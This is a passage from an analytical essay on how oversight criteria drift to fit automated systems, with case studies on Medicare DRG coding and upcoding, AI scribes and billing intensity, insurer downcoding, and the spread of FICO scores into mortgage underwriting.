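The results might not end the dispute. Suchman held that there is no single measure of effective coordination, because people in an organisation want different things from it. A manager might value fewer missed deadlines more than the staff's freedom to turn down work, and the staff might disagree.

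## What counts as drift, and the argument that it happens

Suchman and Winograd could argue about The Coordinator's labels because the designers had published their reasons. A change of criterion is harder to dispute when nobody has announced it. The team installing new software may see it as a faster way to apply the old criterion, and the people affected see only their own results. To find out whether this happens, we need to define exactly what counts as an example.

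### Reshaping and drift

In the definition of reshaping, "criteria" means the conditions that determine how cases are decided in practice, even if the manual lists different ones. An old and a new criterion differ if they would lead to different decisions in some realistic case, even with complete and correct evidence.

To count as reshaping, a change must also have been made to suit a machine. A change meets this condition if the organisation would not have made it had the system been able to process the old evidence just as well, even if the change had other advantages. Denmark's date rule counts because the ministry introduced it to digitise enforcement.

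Reshaping is drift unless someone with authority over the procedure chose the change on its merits. That person has to know that the criterion is changing, have some idea which cases will come out differently, and find that acceptable given the procedure's purpose. Signing a software contract is not enough if the buyer never looked at the formula the software uses. A poor decision that meets these conditions can produce a bad criterion, but not drift. If the city's head of inspections examines the guesthouse formula after a year and keeps it, the drift ends and the formula is policy from then on.

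Political scientists use "drift" differently. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, a theoretical model of how governments adopt AI, uses it to mean officials departing from what elected politicians wanted. Written rules are a familiar remedy because they make such departures easier to spot. A reform that holds every inspector to a formula nobody in charge had considered could therefore reduce drift in Peterson's sense while causing it in the sense used here.

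### Related ideas

People often game a measure once something depends on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control. He recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant it as a humorous aside about monetary targets. The relationships central banks relied on seemed to break down worst for the measures they had chosen as targets, though the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some of the loosening.

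The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further with what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the test. This was gaming but not reshaping, because the test stayed the same.

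The political scientist James C. Scott studied a different process, which he calls making things legible, in which states rename and rearrange things so that outside officials can identify and count them. One of his examples in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) is a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. The state calls it Route 77, so an ambulance dispatcher doesn't have to ask which Durham Road the caller means. Numbering the road involves no pass-or-fail test and doesn't require a computer.

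When officials rely on a simple measure, people may start to game it. Under a French tax introduced in the 1790s, assessors counted doors and windows to estimate quickly how big a house was. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account their health suffered for more than a century.

Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) is about organisations that change so that auditors can check them. According to the London School of Economics, where Power is a professor of accounting, he traced the growth of auditing to a shift from direct government towards regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Organisations adopted numerical measures to make themselves auditable. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), the two anthropologists describe British schools, universities and charities preparing paper trails and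 minutes for outside inspectors.

A charity's trustees might stop approving small payments by telephone and start holding meetings with minutes, so that the auditor has something to read. The auditor still asks whether the trustees approved the spending, and the minutes may be truthful. The charity has changed how it works, but the criterion is the same, and the auditor may be a person with a paper file.

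Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

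Not everyone defers this much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The article also cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgement. The criterion stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the researchers could count mistakes. If the criterion were reshaped to fit the machine's answer, that answer would no longer be counted as a mistake.

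Open reform changes the criterion after a decision on the merits. If a city council raises the minimum width of exits from 800 to 900 millimetres after a fatal fire and publishes its reasons, that is open reform without a machine. Denmark's date rule was both open reform and reshaping. Drift excludes open reform by definition, but it would include the guesthouse formula if the head of inspections had approved the app without examining it. Under that formula, a guesthouse with a locked escape route passes on the first day, before any owner has widened a door and while every inspector can still recognise a dangerous building.

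### The argument in six premises

The argument that such changes happen, and sometimes do harm, runs as follows.

1. An automated system handles only some kinds of evidence well.
2. Because of volume, cost or a legal mandate, organisations send cases to it anyway.
3. People produce records in the form it accepts.
4. The criteria come to match those records.
5. The new criteria miss something that the purpose of the procedure requires.
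6. Nobody with authority over the procedure weighed what the change would lose.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that oversight procedures are reshaped. Adding premise 6 implies that the reshaping is drift, and adding premise 5 as well implies that the drift is harmful. Premise 5 is not part of the definition of drift because a change that nobody considered may be harmless, or even an improvement.

Each premise is plausible, but they all have to hold in the same procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding when the ones before it do. The first four would then all hold in about 41% of procedures, and all six in about 26%. An organisation can prevent harmful drift by making any one of them false.

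### Objections and replies

Language models can read letters, photographs and inspectors' prose, so machines may no longer be limited in the kinds of evidence they handle well. But agencies must also be able to defend their decisions. Peterson argues that because the models' outputs are uncertain, governments can use them in rule-bound work only by adding thresholds, exception rules and requirements to give reasons. If so, the pressure for fixed criteria would move from the system's inputs to its outputs. This claim is theoretical, and how organisations use language models in reviews will test it.

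Organisations can also automate only the simple cases and let people judge the rest by the old criterion, much as Denmark passes cases with doubtful proof to the police. This is a good safeguard as long as the organisation can tell which cases are difficult. If software does the sorting, it relies on the evidence it can process, so a guesthouse with wide exits and a locked kitchen looks simple. Human reviewers also cost money, and Peterson notes that governments with tight budgets struggle to contain the cost of services that depend on labour. Content moderation is a severe test of how much human review organisations keep when the volume is enormous.

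Another doubt is whether new records matter much, since a lecturer can fill in a form and carry on teaching as before. Yet Shore and Wright, both critics of auditing, recall that it drew them towards whatever the auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, and away from teaching, research and looking after students. Their account is testimony rather than measurement. The effect is easier to see where the new record replaces the old one. If inspectors stop writing reports in prose, nobody can consult such reports later, however conscientious the inspectors are. Clinical coding keeps doctors' notes alongside standard codes, so that case should show whether keeping both is enough.

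The step from records to criteria is the easiest to doubt, because a record is only evidence and a sensible reviewer can still ask the original question. The court in Frederiksberg asked whether anyone had proved that the Swedish van lacked a filter. But that happened only after the fine was contested and went to trial, and most cases end much earlier. When a program calculates the result, there may be no reviewer left to ask. Officials also have a reason to prefer criteria that match the file, because they can then justify a decision by pointing to it. Peterson expects agencies to turn broad legal texts into criteria that give stable, reviewable results. Machine-readable security compliance is a test case, since an auditor there could still treat the data as evidence and judge the security separately.

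The old criteria missed things too. Inspectors overlooked hazards before they had tablets, and two inspectors could disagree about the same building. A new criterion can lose something important and still be better overall, so premise 5 shows that something is lost but doesn't settle whether the change is for the worse. In a reply to Scott summarised by Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong makes the similar point that states cannot protect people they cannot see.

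The harm may also take a long time to appear. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony set out to replace mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce or pine, which were easier to count and manage. By Scott's account, the new forests produced wood steadily and cheaply for nearly a century before the soil wore out and production declined. Anyone comparing the two kinds of forest after twenty years would have preferred the new one. Lenders can check credit scoring sooner, at least for approved borrowers, because they soon learn who repays.

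Finally, large organisations rarely install software without approval, so somebody probably signed off on it, and it matters what that person knew. Peterson, drawing on research into officials' discretion, writes that reforms aimed at uniformity can move judgement to the people who design rules, define data and manage exceptions. Someone defining a data field may settle a policy question without the authority to do so, or without even noticing. Testing the software won't necessarily reveal this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, points out that checking a finished product against its specification won't catch errors in the specification itself. A tester could confirm that the guesthouse program correctly compares each width with 800 millimetres without learning anything about the kitchen.

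Still, it is hard to prove that nobody considered a change. Officials may have discussed it without taking notes, or destroyed the papers, as they did after revisions of the international disease list. Where the records are missing, we don't know whether the change was drift. Laws rewritten for automated decisions are easier to judge, because parliaments usually publish their reasons.

### Ten thousand applications

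Suppose an agency gives grants to households in financial hardship. Under the old criterion, caseworkers read letters and bills to decide whether a household is in hardship now. Under the new one, a program approves anyone whose taxable income last year was below a limit. The agency applies both criteria to the same 10,000 applications and gets these results.

| | New criterion approves | New criterion refuses | Total |
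|---|---|---|---|
| Old criterion approves | 3,700 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Old criterion refuses | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The approval rate is 40% either way, so the number of grants stays the same. But 300 people lose a grant, perhaps because they earned well last year and have since lost their jobs. Another 300 gain one, perhaps because they had little income but have large savings. In total, 600 applicants, or 6%, get a different decision.

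If *L* people lose approval and *G* people gain it, the total changes by *G* − *L*, but the number of changed cases is *G* + *L*. An annual report that gives only totals therefore doesn't show how many cases changed. In this example, there could be two totals of 4,000 with no changed cases, or with as many as 8,000 if the two criteria approved entirely different people.

Breaking the totals down by group helps only if the agency records the right groups. An agency that tracks approvals by age and district could miss a change affecting people who have just lost their jobs, because they come from every age group and district. A change in the total would not prove drift, because a recession can bring in poorer applicants while the criterion stays the same.

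The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar pattern when it had to replace the credit score in its household debt statistics. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology Update*, report that the old and new scores align well in aggregate, and that half of borrowers' scores differ by less than 20 points. But only about 85% of people with a subprime score (below 620) on the old measure are also subprime on the new one. The difference hardly affects the bank's charts, but it could decide an application to a lender with a cut-off at 620. The bank was compiling statistics and switched because its data provider was phasing out the old score, so this isn't a case of drift.

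### What evidence would show drift

To show drift in the grants agency, a researcher would first need to establish what the criterion was before and after the change. The manual is a start, but caseworkers may have followed unwritten habits, so the researcher should also read a sample of old decisions. For the new criterion, the program's logic is better evidence than the supplier's description of it.

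Evidence of the reason for the change should come from documents written at the time, such as specifications, tenders and minutes. A note that the agency will use last year's income because the program cannot read letters would be strong evidence of reshaping, while a note that caseworkers had treated similar households unequally would suggest a different motive. These documents may also show who approved the new criterion and whether they knew that some households would lose their grants.

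Finding the changed cases requires judging the same cases twice, as some organisations already do. CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* describes how, for the move to the tenth revision of the disease list, US statisticians classified deaths from a single year under both the old and the new revision, a method called bridge coding. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) gives the first results, from a large share of the death certificates filed in 1996. For each cause, CDC divides the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old one to get a comparability ratio. This ratio has the same weakness as the approval rate, since it equals 1 whenever as many deaths enter a category as leave it. The double-coded records are more useful because they can show which deaths moved.

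Lenders use a similar method. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) defines swap-outs as customers the old model approved and the new one would refuse. A lender can keep its approval rate steady while replacing riskier customers with safer ones, so changing these decisions may be the purpose of the new model.

The agency could judge a random sample of 500 applications twice instead of all 10,000. It should find about 30 changed cases, enough to put the true share between roughly 4% and 8%. But two caseworkers applying the old criterion would also disagree sometimes, so a second caseworker should apply it to part of the sample. If the two disagree on 6% of applications, the 600 changed cases may be only ordinary inconsistency.

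The ordinary level of disagreement can be high. In MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week*, from the US Mortgage Bankers Association, analysts replaced the credit score behind a mortgage decision with one chosen at random from the three credit bureaus. Nearly 68% of borrowers in the 700–719 band stayed in it, so about a third moved without any change in the lending rules. A pattern among the changed cases is therefore better evidence of drift than their number. For example, if most people who lose a grant have recently lost their jobs, chance is an unlikely explanation.

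To find out whether the change did harm, someone has to check the changed cases against the purpose of the grants. Caseworkers could visit the 300 households that lost out and find that most are behind on the rent. They should also visit the 300 that gained, because some may have been in hardship all along but written unconvincing letters.

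## Clinical coding and the medical record

The grants agency was a made-up example, but US government reviewers have judged thousands of real hospital bills twice. They could do this because hospitals keep doctors' notes alongside the codes that determine payment. Hospital billing is therefore a good place to test whether people change their records to suit the system that processes them, and whether the criteria change too.

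### From a hospital stay to a price

Until 1983, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, reimbursed hospitals for their reasonable costs, so a hospital that did more for a patient usually received more. Congress then introduced a fixed price for each type of stay. The *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, explains how Medicare set the price.

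When a patient went home, the doctor listed the diagnoses and procedures on the front of the chart and signed the list. The principal diagnosis was the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, and any others were secondary. A hospital coder then coded the list using the American version of the ICD. A Medicare contractor ran the codes, along with facts such as the patient's age and sex, through a program called GROUPER, which assigned the stay to one of 468 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). Stays in the same DRG needed similar resources on average. Each DRG had a weight, which was its average cost relative to that of all Medicare stays, so a DRG with a weight of 2 cost twice the average. Another program multiplied the weight by the hospital's base payment rate, which depended on things like local wages.

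In 1985 the average base rate for urban hospitals was $2,972. Without local adjustments, these are the prices for two pairs of very similar claims.

| Diagnoses, in the order listed | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Acute gastroenteritis | 0.5593 | $1,662 |
| Acute gastroenteritis, plus a complicating condition | 0.6121 | $1,819 |
| Acute bronchitis, then chronic lung disease | 0.7996 | $2,376 |
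| Chronic lung disease, then acute bronchitis | 1.0412 | $3,094 |

Adding a secondary diagnosis to the gastroenteritis claim raises the price by $157, or 9%, but only if the diagnosis counts as complicating. The developers of DRGs counted a condition as complicating if it was likely to keep the patient in hospital for at least another day, so the code is a proxy for extra care. The order of the codes also affects the price. A patient with chronic lung disease who comes in because of acute bronchitis belongs in the third row, and swapping the two codes adds $718.

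GROUPER uses only the claim, so the hospital gets the lower price if nobody codes a second illness described in the notes, and the higher price if somebody codes an illness the patient doesn't have.

The switch to DRGs based hospital payment on patients' diagnoses instead of on what the hospital had spent. Congress made this change openly to control costs, and would presumably have wanted fixed prices even if computers had been able to read every invoice. The switch was therefore not drift, and probably not a case of reshaping oversight to fit automated systems either. This section is concerned with what hospitals did with their records afterwards.

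### Coding the same charts again

In 1981, before Medicare began paying hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG), the physician Donald Simborg predicted in *DRG Creep* that hospitals would start reporting more cases in the better-paid groups. Upcoding is now the usual term for a hospital's use of a higher-paying code than the facts support.

To find out how common this was, the HHS Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 7,050 records of patients discharged from 239 hospitals between October 1984 and March 1985. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes, and trained technicians recoded each chart, with instructions to ignore honest differences of judgement. If the new codes led to a different diagnosis-related group (DRG), a doctor who had not seen either set of codes reviewed the chart. After weighting for hospital size, the office found that 20.8% of the stays had been assigned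 to the wrong DRG.

Of these errors, 61.7% favoured the hospital, well above the 50% expected from random errors. Studies from before Medicare paid by DRG had found more errors but no clear bias in either direction. Hospitals therefore seem to have coded more carefully once their payment depended on it, but the remaining errors tended to be in their favour. The office put the total overpayment at $308 million a year.

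Nearly half of the errors began with the doctor's choice of diagnosis or procedure, not with the coder. A doctor might list a patient's long-standing emphysema first, although the patient had come in with something else. The doctor may have meant to deceive, or may not have known Medicare's definition of a principal diagnosis. The study was not designed to establish motives.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the study with bills from 1988. The error rate had fallen to 14.7%, and only 51% of the errors favoured the hospital. Overpayments and underpayments came to about $2.6 billion each. Medicare's administrators attributed the improvement to experience, training and outside reviewers who checked hospitals' coding. One kind of error still favoured hospitals, which gained two times out of three when they had put a secondary diagnosis in place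 of the principal one.

The problem of false codes may largely have gone away. But both studies tested the codes against the chart without checking the chart itself. If doctors had started writing down conditions they used to leave out, the technicians would have found those conditions in the notes and marked the codes correct.

### Fuller coding

Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?*, studied the rise in the case mix index between 1986 and 1987, which led Medicare to pay hospitals about $1 billion more. The index is the average DRG weight of a group of patients, so it rises when hospitals report more complex cases. The researchers had a national sample of 7,887 charts recoded to see how much of the rise was real.

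Researchers judged that greater patient complexity accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in payments, and concluded that it justified most of the extra money. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some from changes to the GROUPER software.

More complete coding means listing conditions that patients have but that hospitals used to leave off the claim. It is harder to judge than upcoding because nothing in the record is false. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients for gastroenteritis, and 40 of them have a complicating condition. The hospital used to list the condition for only 20 of them, and received about $169,400 in total at Medicare's 1985 prices. Now it lists the condition for all 40 and receives about $172,500, which is 1.9% more, although the patients are no sicker and get the same care.

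Each new claim is more accurate than the old one. The new claims also make payments fairer between hospitals, because they show which hospitals have sicker patients. The problem is the total amount paid. Medicare calculated the original weights from 1981 records, when the codes had little effect on payment and hospitals had less reason to list everything, so the prices already allowed for some omissions.

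Medicare could correct for this by cutting the base rate by 1.8% to bring total payments back to where they were. But then a hospital that still listed only 20 complications would receive about $3,100 less than before for the same 100 patients. Once most hospitals code fully, the others have to do the same or lose money, even if they were happy with their records.

Here too, recoding the charts can separate fuller coding from a real change in the patients only if the notes stayed equally thorough. If doctors wrote more in 1987 than in 1986, perhaps because the billing office asked them to, some of what Carter and colleagues counted as real complexity was better note-taking.

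In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, the economist Leemore Dafny (2005) isolated the effect of price by comparing pairs of DRGs, one for patients with complications and one for patients without. Until late 1987, Medicare automatically placed any patient over 69 in the higher-paying group. After it dropped that rule, the higher group contained only patients with a recorded complication, and when Medicare recalculated the weights, the price gap widened much more in some pairs than in others. In the pairs where the gap grew most, hospitals moved more of their patients into the higher group, and for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients, or gave them more intensive or better care.

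This is good evidence that hospitals changed their records because of money, since it is hard to see why patients would have become sicker in exactly those pairs where complications paid better. Dafny calls the response upcoding, but claims data cannot show how many of the added codes were false. When complications pay more, a hospital has just as much reason to look for genuine ones as to add false ones.

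I think the hospitals' motive for adding codes had largely nothing to do with software, since they would have had the same reason if clerks had looked up the prices in a printed table. But software did make the scheme practical for more than eight million stays a year, and it removed the reader who might have noticed that a complication seemed trivial. The evidence from the 1980s therefore strongly supports the premise that people produce the records a system accepts, at least when it pays them to. We can infer much less from it about whether they would do so merely because one form is easier for a computer to process.

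### Software that drafts the notes

Software now does some of the writing that doctors and coders used to do themselves. An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check. Other programs scan notes and test results to suggest billing codes, or assign the codes without a human coder. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

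Billing has risen at organisations that use these tools. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. American doctors bill office visits at up to five levels. From 2018 to 2024, the share billed at the two highest levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points for new patients, reaching 80% at one system, and by 7 to 12 points for established patients.

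Those figures don't show how much of the rise came from the scribes. The study has no comparison group, and it starts several years before most doctors had such tools. Visits were being billed at higher levels elsewhere too. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant Health found that the share of physician office visits billed at level 4 for established patients grew from 38.5% to 45% between 2018 and 2023.

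The criteria for setting a visit's level also changed in 2021. The level came to depend less on how fully the doctor had documented the patient's history and examination, and more on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent. Some visits could therefore move up a level even if the patient, the care and the note were the same. The American Medical Association and Medicare's administrators made this change openly, so it was not drift, but it makes differences between 2018 and 2024 hard to interpret.

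Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that scribes record more of what happens in a visit. It considers fraud unlikely because that would require a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That argument is weak, because if several health systems buy software that vendors have tuned to find billable conditions, their coding will rise together without anyone conspiring.

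Vendors advertise the extra income, and one seller of AI scribes claims that its product brings in an additional $13,000 per clinician a year. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a similar figure from an independent report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which found that one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month, or about $12,000 a year. Axios reported that insurers and providers in the institute's working group agreed that coding intensity had risen. Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses that providers put on their claims.

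### Whether the patients or their care changed

If patients really are sicker, they should also be getting more treatment. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The researchers work on the payers' side, with Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers.

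They picked out the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions with a recorded complication had grown fastest. In that group the share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, and at the rest it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. They then looked at hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss in women giving birth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion, had grown by more than 30%.

| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
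|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started with about half the others' rate of coded anaemia, so they may have been missing cases, and catching up could explain some of the rise. But catching up would have taken them only to about 8%, and they reached 12%. Coded anaemia tripled, while transfusions rose by half from a very low level.

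However, transfusions are a narrow measure of care, because a woman can have anaemia without needing blood. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a professional body for people in hospital finance, points out that doctors treat many cases with iron or only monitor the patient.

That is a better defence of the diagnosis than of the higher payment. Complicating conditions raise the payment because they are supposed to require extra work from the hospital. If the hospitals mostly added mild cases that needed little treatment, the codes could all be accurate and still be a worse guide to what the patients cost. The study would need data on iron treatment, blood tests and length of stay to settle this.

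The only direct evidence on whether the codes were accurate comes from one insurer's audit of maternity cases at a hospital system where the share coded with this anaemia had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This suggests serious upcoding there, but the insurer chose an extreme hospital system and did the audit itself. Wennberg and colleagues also don't report the number of charts reviewed or the criteria used.

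The study also does not show that AI was responsible. It sorts hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI, and the link to AI rests mainly on timing. High-severity coding was already rising before these tools became common. According to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), an article for medical coders, federal inspectors found that Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, even as the average length of those stays fell.

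The estimates of the total cost are even less reliable. Wennberg and colleagues attribute $22 million to the anaemia codes, and about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding that increased more than care did. For their overall calculation, they compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. This method counts any increase in complexity as a coding effect, even one caused by patients being sicker.

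The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* gives a much larger figure. It estimates that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide may be tied to AI-enabled coding, but doesn't explain the method. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* partly explains it, saying that the analysts looked for hospitals across the country that followed the same patterns as known AI users. If they counted a hospital as a likely AI user because its coding had risen, they assumed the link they were supposed to measure.

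In September 2026 the association published a new estimate that hospitals' use of AI coding tools had cost its member plans an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of this might be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The companies that make the tools said they were correcting years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

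Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a blog post, reports that in its new analysis the association linked about 70% of the added cost to secondary diagnoses, and noted that a single laboratory value may be enough to suggest one. A low haemoglobin result is already a number in a database, so a program can easily flag anaemia. A patient who is frail, confused and living alone may need far more of the nurses' time, but no single test result shows this need. If software finds the complications, the record may fill up fastest with the ones that are easiest to detect. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, but it would be simple to compare growth in diagnoses that depend on one test result with growth in those that depend on a doctor's description.

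The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated and argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is spreading and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics. This could explain a slow rise across the country, but not why anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and hardly changed at others. The association's complaint that insurers also exaggerate illness is better supported. The government pays private Medicare plans more for sicker members, and Medicare's advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans.

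GAO concluded in July 2026 that the tools' effect on health spending was uncertain and that few independent studies had tested their accuracy. Both conclusions still seem right. There is strong evidence that records have changed, but evidence about patients and their care is limited and comes mostly from organisations with a financial interest.

### Insurers change the test

On 1 October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically downcoding many claims for visits at the top two levels, lowering them by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. HCC Buddy and Digital Health Insights both take this from a policy brief in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

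Whether downcoding changes the criterion depends on what the insurer checks. If somebody reads the note before lowering the claim, the insurer is only enforcing the same criterion more strictly. But the American Hospital Association says that insurers' programs often cut payments without reviewing the medical documentation. In that case, the first payment depends on the contents of the claim rather than the note. A doctor who spent an hour on a difficult decision and documented it properly can be paid at a lower level because the diagnosis codes look routine. That visit is a changed case, and this would be reshaping because a program can check the codes on a claim far more easily than a note.

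The policy would be drift only if nobody in charge at the insurer had considered which honest claims would lose out. A company that launches such a policy on a fixed date has clearly made a decision, but it may have considered only the savings.

Doctors can appeal, and the hospital association says insurers often reverse their own cuts, but appeals are a poor safeguard for small sums. In Trilliant's example, the difference between two levels is $10 to $40, which may be less than the cost of the staff time for an appeal. Large health systems can afford specialists to defend their coding, while a small practice may accept the lower payment. The number of successful appeals will therefore understate the number of wrong cuts.

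Providers filled in their records more completely, and insurers then changed the test because they no longer trusted those records. This order of events differs from the one in the general argument, in which the criteria quietly come to match the new records. Governments can also respond by changing the test, but in public. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* reports that the federal rules for 2027 change how certain diagnoses count towards payments to private Medicare plans.

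Keeping the notes alongside the codes helped settle such disputes in the 1980s, because people could go back to the charts. It helps less when one program drafts the note and another codes it. The note and the codes will usually agree, but that doesn't show that the note is a good account of the visit. A recording of the visit would be a better check. Trilliant argues that AI scribes make auditing easier for this reason, but GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts.

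According to HCC Buddy, the *npj Digital Medicine* brief recommends random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. A hospital could keep the audio from a few hundred visits, with the patients' consent, and ask coders to work from it without seeing the note. If they assigned the same billing levels as the software, the higher billing would reflect more complete coding. An insurer could still object that a condition the doctor mentioned but did nothing about should not raise the price. The audio can't settle that disagreement, which is about what the payment is for.

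## Credit scoring and the loan decision

A loan decision is easier to check than a hospital bill, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. In the 1990s, American mortgage companies replaced much of their staff's judgement with scores calculated from existing records. Researchers can therefore use repayment data to check what the scores missed and how good the staff's judgement had been.

### From judgement to points

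*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how lenders decided before the change. An employee called an underwriter checked each application against limits on the size of the loan relative to the price of the house and on monthly payments relative to income. The payment limits were normally 28% of income for the mortgage alone and 36% with other debts included. An application within every limit was easy to approve. For the rest, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a large deposit made up for high monthly payments. Underwriters learned to do this from older colleagues. But mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters can have seen enough of them to learn which weaknesses mattered most.

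A lender using a scorecard assigns a fixed number of points to each fact about a loan and compares the total with a cut-off. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, produced a one-page scorecard for a programme aimed at lower-income buyers. More points meant more risk, and a loan with 15 or fewer met the company's standards. Foote and colleagues used the scorecard to score three invented loans.

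| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan relative to house price | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO credit score | over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments relative to income | over 50.5%: +30 | below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | fixed: 0 | fixed: 0 | adjustable: +6 |
| Total | 14 (passes) | 17 (fails) | 15 (passes) |

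Loans A and C pass even though debts take up about half of each borrower's income, well above the old limits. Loan B fails despite its modest payments because the borrower's credit score is only 640. An underwriter who stuck to the income limits might have rejected A and C and approved B.

The points reflected statistical models of past loans, in which credit history and the size of the deposit predicted default well but the ratio of debts to income added little. Foote and colleagues explain this with a theory that people default when they lose income, for example by losing a job, while their house is worth less than they owe. Someone whose income has stopped can't make even a small payment, so a low ratio at the start gives the lender little protection.

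### How FICO scores entered mortgage lending

Fair, Isaac and Company developed the FICO score for credit cards, small loans and similar debts, not for mortgages. It runs from 300 to 850 and predicts default from the repayment records that lenders send to credit bureaus. In *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, the sociologist Poon (2009) drew partly on interviews with the firm's former staff to trace how the score reached the mortgage industry. The available records determined what the score measures. It leaves out income and occupation, Poon explains, because the bureaus would find them too expensive to collect and keep up to date.

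Fair Isaac originally planned a separate score for mortgages, using reports that combined the records of several credit bureaus. But mortgage brokers, who earned commission on each loan, could get entries in these reports changed by hand. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae kept adding rules to prevent this. By one account Poon collected, there were eventually so many that nobody who followed every rule would ever have made a loan. The two companies would not accept a score calculated from reports that brokers could influence.

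Freddie Mac used the finished FICO score rather than searching the bureaus' raw data for the combination that best predicted mortgage default, and according to Poon even the score's makers never learned exactly why. In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders explaining how to use the score. Borrowers above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a more comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae adopted the same cutoffs within months, and both companies built scores into the software that lenders used to check whether a loan would qualify.

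The score then spread to lenders that sold their loans elsewhere. Standard & Poor's, which rates securities, offered to test other companies' underwriting software and used FICO scores in the tests, which gave developers a reason to include the scores. In 1998, half of prime loan files and 30% of non-prime ones contained a credit score, and by 2003 nearly all did.

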